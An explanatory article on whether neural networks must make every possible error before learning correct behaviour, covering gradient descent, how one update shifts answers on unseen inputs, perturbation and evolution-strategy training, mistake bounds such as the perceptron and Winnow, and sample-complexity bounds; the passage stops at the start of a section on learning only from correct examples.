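# Whether neural networks can learn correct behaviour without first making every possible error

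## What the question asks

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers use neural networks to recognise images, translate between languages, play games and write text, but they do not choose the weights by hand. The weights start out random, so the untrained network gives useless answers. A training program then changes the weights bit by bit in response to the network's errors.

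Trained neural networks commonly answer correctly in far more cases than the training program ever corrected. This is puzzling on a literal reading of "trial and error". If a network improves only through its mistakes, it would seem to need to make every possible mistake, and most tasks have more possible mistakes than any computer could work through.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

*Hello Deep Learning*, an online tutorial, works through a very small network whose input is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, given as 784 brightness values. The network has one weight per pixel. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by that pixel's weight and adds up the products to get its output. A designer might read an output above zero as "yes, this is a 7" and anything else as "no".

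Larger networks repeat this step in layers. In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, Ajeya Cotra draws one with three inputs, two outputs and ten weights. Six of the weights combine the inputs into two sums. Each sum passes through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and the other four weights combine the results into the two outputs. Big networks follow the same plan, and when Cotra wrote in 2021, the largest in regular use already had hundreds of billions of weights. Nearly anything can serve as input if it is written as numbers. For a tic-tac-toe board, Cotra suggests 1 for an X, −1 for an O and 0 for an empty square.

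Every setting of the weights gives a different function, so training is a search for a good setting. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. Aalto University's *Training a Neural Network* describes the training cycle. The program feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct answer and computes the loss. It then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The list of these responses is the gradient. Gradient descent changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A constant called the learning rate sets the size of the step. In the 784-pixel network, if the total is too high, the weights on bright pixels go down the most. The weights on black pixels don't change, because they added nothing to the total.

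Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's weights using small random batches of examples and may repeat this step millions or billions of times. Aalto University notes that a step of finite size can raise the loss, and that too large a learning rate can make training unstable.

Gradient descent differs from everyday trial and error. A cruder program could change the weights at random, test each change and keep the best one, but with billions of weights it could never test enough changes. Cotra describes gradient descent as a shortcut to trying every possible small change at once, because calculus gives the effect of each change without anyone having to make it. The shortcut applies to changes in the weights, so the network still has to produce an answer on an example before there is any loss to lower.

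The training data are the examples that the program uses to adjust the weights. A low loss on them proves little by itself, because the network might have stored the answers. Researchers therefore set aside other examples, the test data, and never use them to adjust the weights. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, also describes a third set, the validation data, which developers use during training to decide when to stop. Generalisation is correct behaviour on cases that were not in the training data. Memorisation is correct behaviour on a training example that the network would not show if that example had been left out of the training data.

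### Two kinds of trial

The word "trial" covers two rather different events in training.

A labelled example is an input that comes with the right answer, or label. A photograph might carry the label "bicycle". ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, has a thousand possible labels, and a program can write the right one as a list of a thousand numbers, with a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other. Comparing the network's output with that list corrects all thousand possible answers at once. The label is provided whether the network's answer was right or wrong.

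The other is the attempted action. A network that plays a game receives a score, or reward, which in Cotra's example is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The reward measures how good the attempt was but doesn't show what would have been better.

For example, a player with ten possible moves picks one that loses immediately. The loss is evidence against that move but does not help the player choose among the other nine. If the game had lasted another thirty moves, the player could not even tell from the score which move caused the loss.

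Many systems learn both from examples and from their own scored attempts. Developers usually begin training a language model by having it predict the next piece of text that a person wrote, so the text itself supplies the label. They may then have the model write its own answers and score those, either by asking people whether they approve or by running a check, such as testing whether a program the model wrote works.

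### Three meanings of "correct"

A claim that a network has "learned the correct behaviour" can mean at least three things.

- **Right on the training examples.** The network gives the correct answer on every case that the training program used. A lookup table, which just lists those cases with their answers, also does this.
- **Right on most new cases of the same kind.** The network does well on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. Test data measure this, and the result is a percentage.
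- **Right on every possible input.** There is no input at all on which the network gives a wrong answer.

A network that answers 99% of new cases correctly is good enough for many purposes, but it can still be far from correct on every possible input. If the task has a million possible inputs, all equally common, the network is wrong on about ten thousand of them. Testing can't show that a network is correct on every input unless the tester can try them all. This is impossible for a 28-by-28 picture, because even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible pictures would have 237 digits. Nearly all of them would look like static and would never be given to a digit-reading network in use, but they still count as possible inputs.

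In an early discussion of machines that learn, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wrote that learnt processes do not produce results with a hundred per cent certainty. He reasoned that if they did, nobody could unlearn them.

### How many cases and how many rules

The size of the problem is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a rule accepts or rejects each completed copy of a form with 20 tick-boxes. Each box is either ticked or empty, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to fill in the form. A computer can go through that many cases very quickly.

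A rule gives a yes or a no for each of the 1,048,576 completed forms. Each answer is independent of the others, so there are 2^(2^20) possible rules. With two boxes, there are 4 cases and 16 rules. NUS's *Hypothesis spaces* (2004), a set of lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, lists 64 cases and 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 rules for six boxes. With 20 boxes, the number of rules has 315,653 digits, so no learner could reach the right rule by testing them one after another.

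Not every learner has to choose from all of these rules. *Supervised Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes the set of all possible examples, the training examples within it, and the set of input-output rules that the learner may choose from, which is usually called the hypothesis class. The NUS slides also count a much narrower class, in which a rule can only require certain boxes to be ticked and certain others to be empty, and ignores the rest. That leaves three options per box, so there are 3^6 = 729 such rules for six boxes. For 20 boxes there are 3,486,784,401, which a computer could still list in full.

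In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, trying everything is at least conceivable. Cotra imagines writing out every strategy for the game, playing them all against one another and keeping the one that wins most often. The list is finite because a game lasts at most nine moves, but it is much longer than the small board suggests, because each strategy needs an answer to every reply the opponent might make. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) counts two strategies as different if they would ever choose different moves in a situation that both can reach. By that count, the first player has about 10^124 strategies and the second has about 10^443. A complete player needs one of each, which makes about 10^567 combinations, far too many to play against one another.

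Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, according to Plaat, and 255,168 possible games. A short program can visit every position and find the best move in each by working backwards from the finished games. It then plays perfectly without having to compare whole strategies.

Even this is impossible in larger games. Plaat puts chess at about 10^47 positions and Go at about 10^170. In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, still beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo played very well, but its one loss suggests that it did not play correctly in every position.

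### The argument under test

The suspicion that a network would have to make every possible error first can be set out in four steps:

1. A learner finds out that an answer is wrong only by giving it.
2. Each error rules out only itself.
3. The possible errors are too many to try.
4. So trial and error cannot reach correct behaviour.

Turing had a related worry about teaching a machine by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, he argued, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" through Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". He proposed adding other channels, such as instructions in a language, which would greatly reduce the number of blows.

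Turing's limit is weaker than step 2, however. It limits how much a single answer can convey, but one answer may still rule out many possibilities. In Twenty Questions, a good question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers are enough to pick out one item from 1,048,576.

Step 1 looks most secure for attempted actions, because a learner gets no score for a move it never makes. It looks less secure for labelled examples, because labelling a photograph "bicycle" marks the other 999 possible answers as wrong, although the network may have favoured only one of them.

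Most of the evidence concerns step 2, which is false for some procedures. Chess programs have long used a method called alpha-beta search, which drops a candidate move as soon as it finds one reply strong enough to make that move worse than an alternative it has already found. The program never examines the other replies. If a player has ten moves available at each turn and looks six turns ahead, there are a million final positions to consider. By the formula Plaat gives, the method can in the best case find the right move after examining 1,999 of them. But a chess program is given the rules of the game, which guarantee that the skipped replies could not change the choice, while a network learning to read digits has no such guarantee about which pictures belong together.

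Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) observed that simple networks, with inputs wired directly to outputs, tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which lets them perform reasonably on new patterns. Correcting a network's answer on one picture would then also shift its answers on pictures that overlap with it. Those shifts may be wrong, because a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 share a lot of ink but need different answers.

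The arithmetic behind step 3 is sound, but it is less clear whether to count cases, all possible rules, or only the rules in the learner's hypothesis class. The number of those rules that would be good enough also matters. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought there were probably a great many satisfactory solutions. If he was right, a learner could stop long before trying every rule.

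Step 4 needs a clear definition of "correct". Being right on every possible input is a much stricter standard than being right on most new cases, and the argument could succeed against the first standard but fail against the second.

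## What a network learns from one error

During training, a network that recognises pictures or predicts the next word gives every possible answer a probability, and each update can change all of these probabilities at once. A single update is therefore enough to test the argument's claims that a learner finds out an answer is wrong only by giving it, and that each error rules out only that one answer.

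### One labelled example

The last layer of such a network computes a score z for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, written exp(z), and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)]

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is −ln p for the right answer. It is zero when the right answer has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The same loss can be written as the logarithm of the total in the formula above, minus the right answer's score. Its derivative with respect to each score is

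∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where the target yᵢ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. The gradient is simply the predicted probability minus the target.

Suppose a network has one layer of weights, all set to zero, and four possible answers, A to D. Every score is zero, so each answer has a probability of 0.25. The input is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, and its label is A. The gradient is −0.75 for A's score and 0.25 for each of the others. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves A's score to 0.75 and the other three to −0.25. A's probability rises to about 0.475, and the probabilities of B, C and D each fall to about 0.175.

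The update lowers the scores of B, C and D whether or not the network chose them, and even if its answer was already correct. If A had already had a probability of 0.9, the same update would still have raised its score by 0.1. With a thousand equally likely labels, one update lowers the scores of all 999 wrong labels, although each falls by only 0.001.

A wrong answer's probability can rise even when its score falls. Suppose the network gives 0.98 to a wrong answer, B, and 0.01 each to the right answer, A, and a second wrong answer, C. After one step, B falls to 0.91 and A rises to 0.07, but C also rises, to 0.02, because B lost so much probability. The update makes A more likely relative to every wrong answer, but it does not rule any of them out.

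An update that only marks an answer as wrong is less useful. Suppose a network gives four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and one training step makes the last one less likely. The probabilities become about 0.82, 0.14, 0.03 and 0.01. The step has also made the second and third answers less likely, though neither was marked wrong, and it has raised the probability of the first answer, which was already the most likely, whether or not it is right.

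Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They observed it during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. Each update in their experiment was meant to make a preferred answer more likely and a rejected answer less likely. Over eight passes through the data, nearly all the answers they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. The log-probability of the words the model ranked highest rose from −113 to −63.

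### How an update reaches other inputs

In the one-layer network, the step changed A's weights by 0.75 times the input. A's score on a second input therefore changes by 0.75 times the dot product of the two inputs, which is found by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results. When both inputs have length 1, the dot product lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much they overlap. For example, two drawings with 100 inked pixels each, 50 of them in the same places, have an overlap of 0.5 once each is scaled to length 1.

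With an overlap of 0.5, A's score on the second input rises by 0.375 and the other three fall by 0.125. The probability of A on that input goes from 0.25 to about 0.355, although the program has never trained on it. Other overlaps give other results:

| Overlap with the training input | Probability of A after the step | Probability of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.215 |
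| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| −0.5 | 0.168 | 0.277 |

A similar rule holds for networks with many layers. Just as the loss has a gradient with respect to the weights, so does the output on each input. After a small update on input x, the output on another input x′ changes by approximately

−(learning rate) × (overlap of the gradients on x and x′) × (error signal on x)

where the overlap is again a dot product, and the error signal is the predicted probability minus the target. In a one-layer network, the gradient of a score is just the input itself, so inputs overlap when they have active pixels in common. In a deeper network, the overlap also depends on the current weights, so two pictures with little ink in common can still affect each other strongly. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes the effect of one example on another as a similarity multiplied by a force.

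A neural network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so correcting an error on one picture changes weights that the network will also use on pictures it has never seen. The claim that each error rules out only itself would be true of a lookup table, which has a separate entry for every input, so correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged.

This helps only if inputs that overlap tend to need the same answer. Ren and Sutherland trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that an update on a picture of a 4 raised the probability of "4" on other pictures of 4s. It also raised the probability of "4" on pictures of 9s, where that answer is wrong, but hardly affected pictures that looked very different. Over the course of training, the network gave noticeably more probability to the wrong digit when two digits look alike, such as 4 and 9 or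 3 and 5.

They then measured the effect in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. After every 25 updates, they checked the probability it gave to various other responses to 500 of those questions.

- The answers used in training became steadily more likely.
- Rephrasings of those answers, which were not in the training data, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely.
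- Random strings of words, and the right answers with their words shuffled, became less likely from the start.

Ren and Sutherland explain the pattern by two opposing effects. Training on an answer raises the probability of similar responses because they overlap with it. But the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so any gain for the trained answer must lower the combined probability of the others. Early in training, the errors are large and the overlap is strong enough to make the rephrasings more likely. As the errors shrink, the loss of probability to the trained answer outweighs this gain. An error can therefore affect responses the model never practised, but the benefit can be temporary.

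The models' measure of similarity also differed from a human reader's. Answers written by ChatGPT affected one another strongly even when their meanings were quite different, perhaps because they used the same phrases.

### When shared weights do harm

An update for one input can make the network's output on another worse, which researchers call interference. The damage is usually limited as long as both inputs stay in the training data. If training on a 4 makes the network more likely to call a 9 a "4", the next 9 produces a larger loss and therefore a larger correction. These corrections do not remove all interference. Ren and Sutherland's language models kept becoming more likely to answer a question with the preferred answer to a different training question, which may be one reason why fine-tuned models make things up.

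If the old examples are no longer in the training data, nothing corrects the damage and the network can lose old abilities. This is called forgetting, and it can affect new behaviour too. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* notes that further training easily reverses the changes made by fine-tuning on narrow data, and that mixing in some of the original training data helps. Its experiments on a language model with 70 million weights split the damage from each later step into parts due to gradient overlap and to the curvature of the loss. Curvature mattered more when the fine-tuning data was more concentrated, so the simple overlap rule is less reliable for such data.

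Gradient descent does not move a network's weights in random directions, so training on a new task can damage earlier behaviour even in a large network. If the updates were random, that behaviour should survive, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves a theorem to this effect about random updates, then shows that real fine-tuning runs systematically violate its prediction. The shared structure that lets a correction improve behaviour on unseen cases can also let it make that behaviour worse.

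### Changing the weights blindly

All of this requires the gradient, and the standard way to compute it is backpropagation. It starts with a forward pass, in which the network computes its output layer by layer. The training program then works through the layers in reverse. For each unit, it calculates how much a small change in that unit would change the loss, and it reuses this number for every weight that feeds the unit. The backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so computing the derivatives for all the weights takes about as much as three, whether there are a thousand weights or a billion.

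Without backpropagation, a program could nudge one weight at a time and measure the loss after each nudge. For a model with 7 billion weights, a single update would take 7 billion extra forward passes. Another option is weight perturbation, which adds a little random noise to all the weights at once. If the loss falls, the program moves the weights in the direction of the noise, and if the loss rises, it moves them the opposite way, so a bad trial is as useful as a good one. But each trial yields only the change in the loss, a single number that combines the effects of all the random changes.

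Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, worked out how much slower this is. They analysed a one-layer network with N inputs and M outputs, learning to copy another network of the same shape. They compared gradient descent, weight perturbation and node perturbation, which adds noise to the M outputs instead of the weights. With the best learning rate for each method, the number of examples needed to cut the removable error to about 37% of its starting value is roughly:

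- N for gradient descent
- M × N for node perturbation
- M × N² for weight perturbation.

Weight perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of weights, because only one component of the random noise lies along the gradient. Averaging away the rest takes about as many trials as there are weights. One simulated network had 20 inputs and 25 outputs, and therefore 500 weights. It would need 20 examples with gradient descent, 500 with node perturbation and 10,000 with weight perturbation.

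Werfel and colleagues add that this is a kind of worst case, because their inputs varied equally in every direction. If a problem depends on fewer directions, the penalty can be smaller. The penalty also applies to learning at the fastest possible rate. At a very low learning rate, all three methods improve at the same pace, because gradient descent is then learning far more slowly than it could.

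*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) compares weight perturbation with backpropagation in a network with a hidden layer and about 79,500 weights. After ten passes through the training data, weight perturbation reached 90.2% accuracy on test pictures and backpropagation reached 97.4%. Weight perturbation eventually reached about 97%, but only after some 450,000 updates, while the ten passes with backpropagation took 150. Blind trials could therefore find a good solution, but they needed about 3,000 times as many updates, which is still well below one trial per weight for each step of gradient descent. Weight perturbation did worse in networks with five hidden layers, reaching 73.1% after ten passes.

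### Evolution strategies

If the penalty always grew with the number of weights, perturbation would be hopeless for large language models. Recent work on evolution strategies, a family of methods that try out many randomly altered copies of a model, shows that it can work for fine-tuning. The version in recent use repeats four steps:

1. Make several copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
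2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Work out how far each score is above or below the average.
4. Change the original weights by a weighted average of the noise, with positive weight for copies that scored above average and negative weight for those below.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to fine-tune all the weights in models with up to 8 billion weights. It used only 30 copies per step, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. In the test task, Countdown, the model must reach a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights went from 31.2% to 66.8% correct. The best result from the reward-based methods tested for comparison, which use backpropagation, was 55.1%.

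Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, did not find the same advantage. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO, one of those reward-based methods, using two smaller models on four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. On Countdown with a Llama model the gap was large, at 37.6% against 15.2%. The claim that evolution strategies beat backpropagation is therefore doubtful, but the finding that they work with 30 copies is better established, since both groups saw it.

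Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) studied such a run in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 500 steps, testing 30 altered copies at each step, or 15,000 trials in all. That is about one trial for every 470,000 weights, although each trial involved answering 800 problems. Early on, some copies scored better than the model they were made from. Later, nearly every copy scored worse, yet the model kept improving.

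Dailey and colleagues argue that random noise of this size damages all the copies by a similar amount, because in a space with so many dimensions they all end up almost equally far from the original. The differences between their scores still show which directions are less harmful. Averaging keeps the useful component of the noise and shrinks the rest, so a program can evidently learn from attempts that all fail, provided that some fail by more than others. Smaller noise produced some better copies, but training made less progress because small irregularities in the scores hid the useful differences. Following only the best of the 30 copies also did worse than averaging.

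Dailey and colleagues estimate that these steps move the weights about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. More copies would reduce this noise, but the gain per step levelled off at around 30 copies because the remaining noise did little harm to performance on the task.

Training on one task may damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. With evolution strategies, the HellaSwag score fell by about 10% from its best level, and it kept falling after performance on Countdown had stopped improving. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. A long enough move in a random direction can damage old abilities, even though the direction may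 have very little overlap with them.

It is not settled why 30 copies are enough. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that only a small number of directions matter much when fine-tuning a language model, and that this number does not grow in proportion to the model's size. If so, many random changes would share a useful component. In their tests on models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, small sets of random changes included improvements at every size. This supports the proposal only indirectly, because they did not measure the number of important directions.

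Earlier evidence points the same way. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that fine-tuning could work about as well when a model's weights were allowed to vary along only a small number of dimensions. Werfel and colleagues expected a smaller penalty in this kind of case.

These models had already learned a great deal through backpropagation before anyone perturbed them. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that evolution strategies need large populations of altered copies to train a language model from scratch.

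## How many mistakes a learner makes before it is right

A single correction can change a network's answers on many inputs. For some learners, mathematicians have also proved an upper limit, called a mistake bound, on the number of corrections a whole task can require, whatever the order of the examples.

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes the usual setting for counting mistakes. In each round, the learner sees an example, answers yes or no, and then finds out whether it was right. There is no separate training phase, so every wrong answer counts. An adversary may choose the examples and their order to cause as many errors as possible, but all the right answers must follow one fixed rule from a hypothesis class that the learner knows in advance.

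### Halving the list of rules

The halving algorithm starts with a list of every rule in the class. For each new example, it gives the answer that most of the remaining rules give. Once it learns the right answer, it crosses out every rule that gave the wrong one.

The algorithm predicts by majority vote, so when it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and it removes them. It never removes the correct rule. A list of |H| rules can halve at most log₂|H| times before only one rule is left, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes.

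For a form with 20 tick-boxes, there are 3,486,784,401 rules that only require certain boxes to be ticked or empty. The halving algorithm finds the right one after at most 31 mistakes. If the class contains every possible rule for the form, the bound rises to 1,048,576, the number of ways to fill in the form. An adversary can then show each completed form once and declare every answer the learner gives wrong, because any set of answers fits some rule in the class. A learner with no restriction on its rules may therefore have to make an error on every case.

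The number of mistakes depends on the majority vote as well as the class of rules. Suppose the correct rule accepts exactly one of the 1,048,576 completed forms. One learner picks any rule that still fits and follows it until it fails. An adversary can make this learner accept the wrong form 1,048,575 times, because each error rules out only that form. The halving algorithm rejects nearly every form it sees, because nearly all the remaining rules do, and it makes at most one mistake before it identifies the correct rule.

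The bound limits the number of errors but not the computation. The algorithm has to apply every remaining rule to every example, which is impossible with, say, 2^100 rules.

### The fewest mistakes any learner can guarantee

The bound of log₂|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of rules in the class, is sometimes far too high, since one mistake can be enough for a class of a million rules. The exact minimum depends on how many times an adversary can contradict the learner while at least one rule in the class still fits every answer given.

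The adversary can plan its examples as a tree. The first example is at the root, and its "yes" and "no" branches each lead to another example. The adversary follows whichever branch contradicts the learner's answer. If the tree is d levels deep and every path through it agrees with at least one rule in the class, the adversary can force d mistakes. The depth of the deepest such tree is the Littlestone dimension of the class.

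Littlestone proved that a learner can always match this number. The learner works like the halving algorithm, but it predicts with the group of rules that allows the deeper tree, not the larger group. Every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, because if both groups allowed trees of the original depth, joining those trees under the current example would make a deeper tree than the class allows. In one of Littlestone's examples, with nine rules and eight possible inputs, an adversary can force three mistakes from the halving algorithm but only two from the optimal learner.

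A cut-off rule answers "yes" below some point on a scale and "no" above it. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, the Littlestone dimension is 10, the number of steps needed to find the cut-off by halving the range each time. If the cut-off can be any real number, the adversary can always ask about a point in the middle of the remaining range, so the dimension is infinite and even this very simple class has no mistake bound.

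Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, worked out the exact dimension for rules that answer "yes" between two points on a scale with a fixed number of positions. The natural learner waits for its first "yes" and then searches for each end by halving. For 50,847 of the scale lengths below 100,000, an adversary can force it to make one mistake more than necessary. On random sequences, though, their worst-case optimal learner makes more mistakes on average than the natural one.

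Littlestone's result covers deterministic learners. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives the corresponding exact result for the expected number of mistakes made by randomized learners.

### The perceptron

The perceptron, an early one-layer neural network, has a mistake bound even though it doesn't keep a list of rules. Like the 784-pixel network, it answers "yes" if its weighted total is above zero. It changes its weights only after a mistake, adding the input to them if the right answer was "yes" and subtracting it if the right answer was "no".

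*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short proof of a theorem Novikoff published in 1962. Suppose no input is longer than R, and some setting of the weights separates the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs with every input at least γ from the boundary. The perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes.

The proof follows two quantities as the number of mistakes, M, grows:

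1. Let v be a list of weights of length 1 that separates the inputs with gap γ. Each correction increases the dot product of the perceptron's weights with v by at least γ. Starting from zero, it is at least Mγ after M mistakes.
2. Each correction adds at most R² to the squared length of the weights. The input was on the wrong side of the boundary, so the correction points partly against the current weights or at right angles to them. After M mistakes, the length is at most R√M.
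3. The dot product with v cannot exceed the length of the weights. So Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, even on an endless sequence of examples. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the bound does not depend on the dimension of the data, so the limit is 100 whether each input has 784 numbers or 784 million. Reducing γ to 0.01 would raise the limit to 10,000.

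Real data often have no clean gap. Mohri and Rostamizadeh also give bounds for this case, which add a penalty for every example that falls short of the gap. An example exactly on the boundary has a penalty of 1, and an example on the wrong side has a larger one. If the penalties total L, the learner makes at most (R/γ + √L)² mistakes. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 25 examples on the boundary, the limit rises from 100 to 225.

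### Winnow and irrelevant features

The number of dimensions can still matter indirectly, because extra inputs can make R larger. Suppose each example lists 1,000 features as present or absent, and the answer is "yes" if at least one of three particular features is present. The other 997 are irrelevant, but an example may have all of them, which makes its input vector long and so increases R. If the perceptron learns its threshold as the weight on an extra input that is always 1, the bound is about 13,000 mistakes.

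Littlestone's algorithm Winnow makes far fewer mistakes. Every weight starts at 1, and Winnow answers "yes" when the weights of the features present add up to more than half the number of features. If it wrongly answers "no", it doubles the weights of the features present. If it wrongly answers "yes", it sets those weights to zero.

Winnow never sets the weight of a relevant feature to zero, because "yes" is correct whenever that feature is present. Each time Winnow wrongly answers "no", it doubles at least one relevant weight, and after about log₂ n doublings that weight is large enough to produce a "yes" by itself. Wrong "yes" answers cannot greatly outnumber wrong "no" answers, because each wrong "yes" removes weight that came from the starting values or earlier doublings. If k of the n features are relevant, Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes.

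With three relevant features, Winnow makes at most 61 mistakes if there are 1,000 features in total, and at most 121 if there are a million. Littlestone also showed that no learner can do much better. In the 1,000-feature case, an adversary can force any learner to make at least 24 mistakes. Winnow's guarantee depends on the answer having the assumed form.

### From mistakes to examples

None of these bounds limits when the last mistake occurs. Littlestone notes that an adversary could repeat one easy example indefinitely before showing something new. Stronger guarantees are possible if the examples come at random from a fixed source and the learner later faces cases from that same source.

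In that setting, few mistakes imply good performance on new cases, because the learner answers each example before it sees the label. Suppose a perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes on a million random examples. By a theorem in Mohri and Rostamizadeh, a learner can then choose one of the settings that the perceptron's weights passed through and, with 99% confidence, that setting will be wrong on no more than about 2.6% of new cases.

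A different bound counts examples instead of errors. It applies to any learner that ends up with a rule from a finite class that fits all its training examples, however it found that rule. Let ε be the largest acceptable share of errors on new cases, and δ the acceptable risk of an unrepresentative sample. As *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) states it, a sufficient number of examples is

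m = (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula.

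For a class of 2^100 rules, with ε and δ both 0.01, ln|H| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so the learner needs about 7,400 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only 69 more examples. The table uses the same ε and δ for other classes.

| Hypothesis class | Examples that guarantee at most 1% errors |
|---|---|
| Narrow rules for a form with 20 boxes | 2,700 |
| 2^100 rules | 7,400 |
| 784 weights of 16 bits each | 870,000 |
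| Every rule for a form with 20 boxes | 73 million |
| 7 billion weights of 16 bits each | 7.8 trillion |

For the class of every rule, the bound asks for about 70 times as many examples as there are different forms.

The formula assumes that the class contains a correct rule. Without that assumption, *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* gives a bound with ε² in place of ε. For 2^100 rules, this bound requires about 1.5 million examples and guarantees only that the learner's error rate will be within one percentage point of that of the best rule in the class.

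An infinite class can also be learnable from random examples. Cut-offs on a continuous scale have no mistake bound, but a learner can place its cut-off at the highest example labelled "yes". After 461 random examples, there is a 99% chance that it will be wrong on at most 1% of new cases. The relevant measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the rules in a class can assign every possible combination of answers. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off rule can assign "no" to a lower point and "yes" to a higher one.

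### Why these bounds say little about large networks

Inoue's digit-reading network had about 79,500 weights, and MNIST has 60,000 training pictures. If each weight takes 16 bits and the network classifies every training picture correctly, the finite-class formula gives an upper limit of about 1,470% on its error rate for new pictures. This limit is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The same network, trained with ordinary backpropagation, misread 2.6% of test pictures.

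Researchers call such bounds vacuous, and calculating them more carefully would not fix the problem. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) cites a proof by Nagarajan and Kolter that a bound covering a fixed set of possible networks must be vacuous in deep learning. Such a set includes networks that have memorised random noise, and the bound has to allow for them even if training on real data would never produce them. The survey reviews newer bounds that cover only the weight settings that training visits.

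Another approach gives different rules different prices. Before seeing any data, the analyst assigns each rule h a prior weight P(h), and the weights of all the rules add up to at most 1. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the following bound, written here for a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on the n training examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

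If short descriptions get larger prior weights, a rule that compresses to a small file has a small penalty, however many other rules the network could have represented. For example, if a network trained on 60,000 pictures compresses to 10,000 bits, then with δ = 0.01 its error on new pictures is at most 24 percentage points above its training error. If describing the network took all 1,272,000 bits of its weights, the penalty would be 271 points. According to Wilson, bounds of this kind give meaningful guarantees even for models with billions of weights.

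The guarantees for language models can still be loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of weights with a measure based on the model's tens of thousands of internal features. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the resulting upper limit on the loss was 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. With a smaller calibration sample of 32,000, the limit was 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

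These bounds explain how a learner could generalise from a huge class if it ended up with a compressible rule, but not why training would find one.

### Learning only from correct examples

In all the settings so far, the learner finds out when it is wrong, or sees labels of both kinds. A person or program that learns a language from text sees only correct sentences and is never told which other strings of words are wrong.

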